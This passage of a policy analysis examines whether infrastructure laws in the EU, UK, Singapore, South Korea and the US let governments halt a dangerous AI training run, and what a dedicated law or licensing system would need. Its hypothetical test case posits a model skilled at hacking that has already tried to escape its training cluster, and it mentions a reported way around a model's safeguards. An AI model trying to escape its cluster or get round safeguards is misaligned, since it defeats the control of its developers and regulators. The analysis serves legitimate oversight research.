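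Suppose instead that the evaluator warns that the model is very good at breaking into computer systems and has already tried to get out of the cluster. Most infrastructure laws treat the two cases differently, because they protect computer systems and the services that run on them.

| Law | Closest power | Pathogen case | Hacking case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 | Binding instructions to the provider | No | To isolate the cluster, but probably not to end the run |
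| UK bill | Direction from a minister | Doubtful | Probably |
| Singapore bill | Suspending the provider's licence, or emergency measures | Possibly, by suspending the licence | Yes, if the model threatens a major service |
| South Korea: infrastructure laws | Orders to protect or restore a facility | No | To protect the facility, but probably not to end the run |
| United States | None that comes with designation | No | No |

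Under NIS2, an authority can instruct a provider to take the measures needed to prevent an incident. An incident must compromise data or a service, so a model's dangerous biological capabilities would not count as one. A hacking risk gives the authority a reason to act, but only to protect systems. The provider could comply by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks while training continues. NIS2 does not limit what member states do under their own national-security laws, so some governments may have other powers.

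South Korea's infrastructure laws have the same limit, and its AI Data Center Special Act relies on notices, so the government has no licence to withdraw. Under the AI Basic Act, the science minister can order a developer to stop or correct a breach of its duties. But a developer that has properly assessed and reported the risk might not be in breach.

### How far a British direction could go

In the bill as introduced in the UK Parliament, clause 43 would let a minister order a regulated company "to do, or not to do, a particular thing". The order could require the company to disable facilities or stop using a service, so a minister could use it to shut down a cluster. But the minister could give the order only if a compromise of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, created a risk to national security.

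The developer's cluster would probably count as a relevant system, because the bill treats running a large enough data centre as an essential activity in itself. The minister would not have to identify another essential service, such as a hospital, that depended on the site. Clause 43 also does not expressly require the threatened system to belong to the company that receives the order. If the model could break into NHS computers, the minister could argue that this justified an order to the operator of the data centre where the model was training.

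The pathogen case is harder because the harm could occur without anyone compromising a computer. The minister's best argument would be that thieves could copy the weights and use the model to make a weapon, so weak security at the cluster would itself endanger the country. But a direction must be necessary and proportionate, and the obvious remedy for weak security is to improve it. The minister could justify stopping the run only if nobody could protect the weights in time.

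A developer's lawyers would also point out that in September 2026 the government rejected Alex Sobel's clause on shutting down AI systems, which suggests that ministers did not want such a power. But the government has since rewritten this part of the bill, and the final trigger may be broader.

The procedure would suit an emergency. The minister must normally consult the company first, but can skip this if consultation would harm national security. The minister can also forbid the company to reveal that the direction exists. A developer might then lose access to its machines without learning why, which would make the direction hard to challenge.

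### Singapore's public-interest ground

Singapore's emergency powers require a threat to the continuity of a major service, so they would not cover the pathogen case. However, the Infocomm Media Development Authority can suspend a security licence on public-interest grounds without such a threat. Public interest is the broadest ground in any of the five regimes, and a government could plausibly apply it to a provider that insisted on hosting a dangerous run.

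A court might still object that Parliament passed the law to make digital infrastructure more reliable. Suspension would also cut off all the provider's customers. If the provider were Amazon or Microsoft, this would cause the kind of outage that the law exists to prevent, so a threat to suspend it would hardly be credible. A licence condition would be more precise, since it could require the provider to stop supplying any training cluster that the authority named.

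Both routes are slow, since a suspension takes at least 14 days and a new licence condition at least 28. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the 20,000 chips would do this much more training in 14 days:

20,000 × (2.2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.21 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is twice the EU AI Act's threshold. For an in-house cluster, the authority could instead use the energy licence to reduce the site's permitted electrical load, again on public-interest grounds. No other power in Singapore's bill applies as directly to a developer that trains on its own machines.

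### What the United States has done instead

In the United States, designation as critical infrastructure does not give the government power to issue orders. Ramzanali (2025) writes in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, that designating cloud computing would bring more sharing of threat information, federal tracking of important data centres, better coordination between agencies, and use of the Defense Production Act, for example to allocate cloud capacity for defence.

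Under the most aggressive reading of these powers, the president could use the Defense Production Act to order the provider to give the 20,000 chips to the military, and the developer would lose its cluster. But the government would need a real defence use for the chips. If they then sat idle, a court would probably see the order as an improvised ban on training. The developer could also take its latest copy of the weights to another provider.

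In June 2026 the government turned to export controls. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its Fable 5 and Mythos models. Amazon had warned the officials of a way around Fable's safeguards that could expose its hacking abilities. Strict export controls then led Anthropic to take both models offline entirely.

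The episode shows that a government can act within hours without an infrastructure law. But it concerned finished models with users abroad, and a training run in Texas may involve no export. The government could try to stretch its powers to cover the run, because American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Such an order might keep many of a developer's engineers away from a model, but American staff could continue the run.

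Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc". The warning went to the Treasury Secretary, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. A less well-connected company might not have known whom to call.

### Keeping services running and switching them off

Infrastructure laws require providers to prevent interruptions, and pausing a training run would interrupt service. At $2 per chip-hour, a provider that switched off the 20,000 chips would lose about $960,000 a day. Under a literal reading of NIS2's financial criterion, the shutdown would become a significant incident within a day. The provider would then have to report it to an authority, which might be the same one that requested the shutdown.

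In practice the conflict is milder for training than for most computing. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training so they can resume from the last copy after a fault. OpenAI voluntarily paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). If a cluster only trains models, stopping it deprives nobody outside the developer of a service, so it is relatively safe to switch off but also a poor candidate for designation.

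Stopping a training run conflicts seriously with keeping essential services running when a customer uses the same account to train one model and run another for hospitals. Providers cannot easily cut off just one model, so an order would have to name specific machines, and someone would have to know which ones were doing the training.

Under clause 44 of the UK bill, a direction can override another regulatory requirement. If a company cannot reasonably obey both, the minister can notify it of this, and the other requirement then gives way as far as the two conflict. NIS2 has no similar rule for an order to stop a customer's work.

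A 2025 Texas law already requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for cutting off their grid power in a severe shortage. The law is meant to preserve power for other customers, so a model's danger would not be grounds for using that equipment. Still, it shows that legislators can require a large site to be easy to stop.

The choice of regulator matters too. Ministers and the public will judge a resilience regulator by how few outages occur, so its staff would have little reason to order an outage themselves. Few of them would know how to evaluate an AI model.

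### Does designation entrench the companies it covers?

Critics can argue that designation makes the largest companies harder to control. A designated provider gets help from the security services and a regular channel to ministers. It can ask for priority when power is short, perhaps including an exemption from rules like those in Texas. As more public services come to depend on it, officials become more reluctant to punish it. A frontier developer that uses the provider would also train in a better-protected building with more reliable power.

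The usual reply is that governments both protect and control utilities. Ramzanali cites the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required American railways to charge reasonable prices, publish them and treat customers fairly. A power company may have a guaranteed market, but it cannot set its own prices or cut off customers at will.

The comparison with utilities supports regulation more than designation. Congress made railways controllable by imposing duties on them, whereas American designation imposes none. A government that grants the status first and plans to add duties later gives up its best bargaining position, because the companies already have the status they wanted. The entrenchment argument is therefore strongest in the United States and weaker in Singapore, where the licence imposes duties and penalties from the start.

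A government can still depend on a company it regulates strictly. It can fine a company that runs its tax system, for example, but can hardly shut that company down. This is another reason to prefer narrow orders about one cluster to powers over a provider's whole business.

### The Vanderbilt model text

A draft federal bill in Ramzanali's paper would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to designate cloud computing as a critical-infrastructure sector and 180 days to issue guidance. It would also give the Bureau of Industry and Security 90 days to finalise the 2024 rule on identifying foreign cloud customers.

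But the draft would remove that rule's requirement to report large training runs. Ramzanali notes that civil-society groups considered the requirement unworkable and unsupported by proven risks. Under the draft, the government would learn who a provider's foreign customers were, but it would get no report when one of them trained a frontier model and would gain no power to stop the run.

Some of the competition rules would affect oversight more than the security rules would. Section 102 would ban a provider from discriminating among similar customers in access, price or quality. If a provider cut off a developer because it suspected the developer's model was dangerous, the developer could sue for three times its losses. The provider could reduce this risk by publishing a policy that applied equally to every customer above a certain size, but it would still have to defend each decision. If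 lawmakers also wanted providers to refuse dangerous customers, they would need to exempt refusals made under a government order.

Section 101 of the draft could help overseers considerably by banning companies that sell cloud infrastructure from owning businesses that develop AI models. Providers now have financial reasons to protect their customers. By September 2025, according to Ramzanali, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. A company that reported or disconnected one of these developers would damage its own investment. The draft would force it to give up such a stake if the stake gave it influence over the developer's strategy or access to the developer's sensitive information.

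Google would have to separate its cloud from Google DeepMind. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent, have about 48 percent of the leading developers' computing. If DeepMind also became an ordinary cloud customer, the share with an independent provider could rise to about 74 percent:

(1.74 + 1.19 + 1.58) ÷ 6.13 ≈ 0.74

Google might instead leave the AI chips with DeepMind when splitting the company. DeepMind would then still train its models in-house, and overseers would gain nothing.

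### The proposal to let the government block training

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more direct approach. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

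The part on testing would let the government block model releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public, as quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Parekh describes this power, together with the pacing measures, as close to a licence to train.

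Under this proposal, the government could act in both test cases, because the trigger is a risk to the public, not a threat to a computer system. The power would work the same way whether the developer owned or rented its chips.

Amodei would have an agency block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should be able to block training but expects disputes over the judgements involved, because the science of measuring AI risk is still immature. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Cloud providers would be more useful for enforcing a cap, because they can help check computing use from their billing records but cannot tell from those records whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

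David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill written by Anthropic. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ FLOP, which Sacks said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

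Sacks is right that the threshold is low enough to affect start-ups. At the prices and chip speeds assumed earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP on Rubin chips would cost about $4 million, which many start-ups can raise. But Congress could raise the threshold. The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against the power to stop training, since Anthropic would be among the first companies whose training an agency could block. The charge is stronger against the details of the rules, because large companies can more easily afford audits, and an agency without its own experts would have to rely on those companies' experts.

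Critics of the AI industry share part of this concern. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rules without copying a company's draft, but it does not show that the government should lack the power to pause or stop a training run.

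### What a new law would have to say

Whoever drafted it, a law on stopping training would have to settle several points that infrastructure law leaves open:

- **Purpose.** It would need to cover serious harm from a model, including harm that never touches a computer system.
- **Evidence.** It would have to say which test results or incidents justify an order, and who interprets them.
- **Speed.** An agency might issue an order within hours that lapsed after two weeks unless a court confirmed it.
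- **Scope.** The order should name the cluster and leave other customers, and the developer's finished models, running.
- **Copies.** It should cover saved weights, or the developer could resume the run elsewhere.
- **Providers.** A provider that obeyed would need protection from lawsuits and from its own continuity duties.

The court deadline matters because a mistaken pause would be expensive. Pausing the 20,000 chips for 60 days would waste about $58 million in rent if the developer had to keep paying. Pausing a cluster of 1.5 million H100s would cost about $72 million a day at the same price per chip-hour. Without a quick appeal, a developer could win its case after the delay had cost it more than the run was worth.

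Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that regulators should assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, rather than wait for a release. A company that wants to launch a product will press for quick approval, and an unreleased model can still be stolen or misused. Regular assessments would also give an agency findings to act on before a training run ended.

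Amodei argues that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Victims could then sue over harm from a model that the agency had chosen not to block.

### A duty on developers or a licence for each run?

A legislature could require developers to assess their models and obey orders to stop, or it could ban large training runs without a licence. The main difference is that a run could go ahead under the first approach unless the agency ordered it to stop, but would have to wait for the agency's approval under the second. An understaffed licensing agency would therefore delay safe runs as well as dangerous ones.

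| | Duty on developers | Licence for large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer assesses the risk and notifies the agency | The agency must approve the run |
| To stop a run | The agency issues an order | The agency refuses, suspends or withdraws the licence |
| Provider as a second source | Reports unusually large use that the developer has not declared | Reports large clusters with no matching licence |
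| Provider as enforcer | Cuts off a developer that ignores an order | Does not supply the cluster without a licence |

Neither a licensing system nor a duty on developers strictly needs the compute provider, since a court can order a developer to stop and fine it if it refuses. But the provider is more useful under licensing. It could ask for a licence number before connecting more than a set number of chips, much as a pharmacist asks for a prescription, and would not have to judge the model or read the customer's code. Under a duty on developers, there may be no document to ask for, and the provider would become involved only once something looked wrong.

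Providers would be most useful against a developer that hid a run or defied an order. A cloud company can cut off a cluster in minutes, long before a court could collect a fine. The company would need to receive the order directly, and other providers would need to know about it so that the developer could not move the run to one of them. An infrastructure regulator could help even without the power to judge models, because it would already have emergency contacts at each company.

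None of this works for a developer that trains in its own data centre. The agency would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers or, as a last resort, the electricity supplier. Cutting the power would stop everything at the site, including the cooling and any models serving the public, so the agency would need a mechanism for safely shutting down part of the site. A licence could require the developer to install one before training began.
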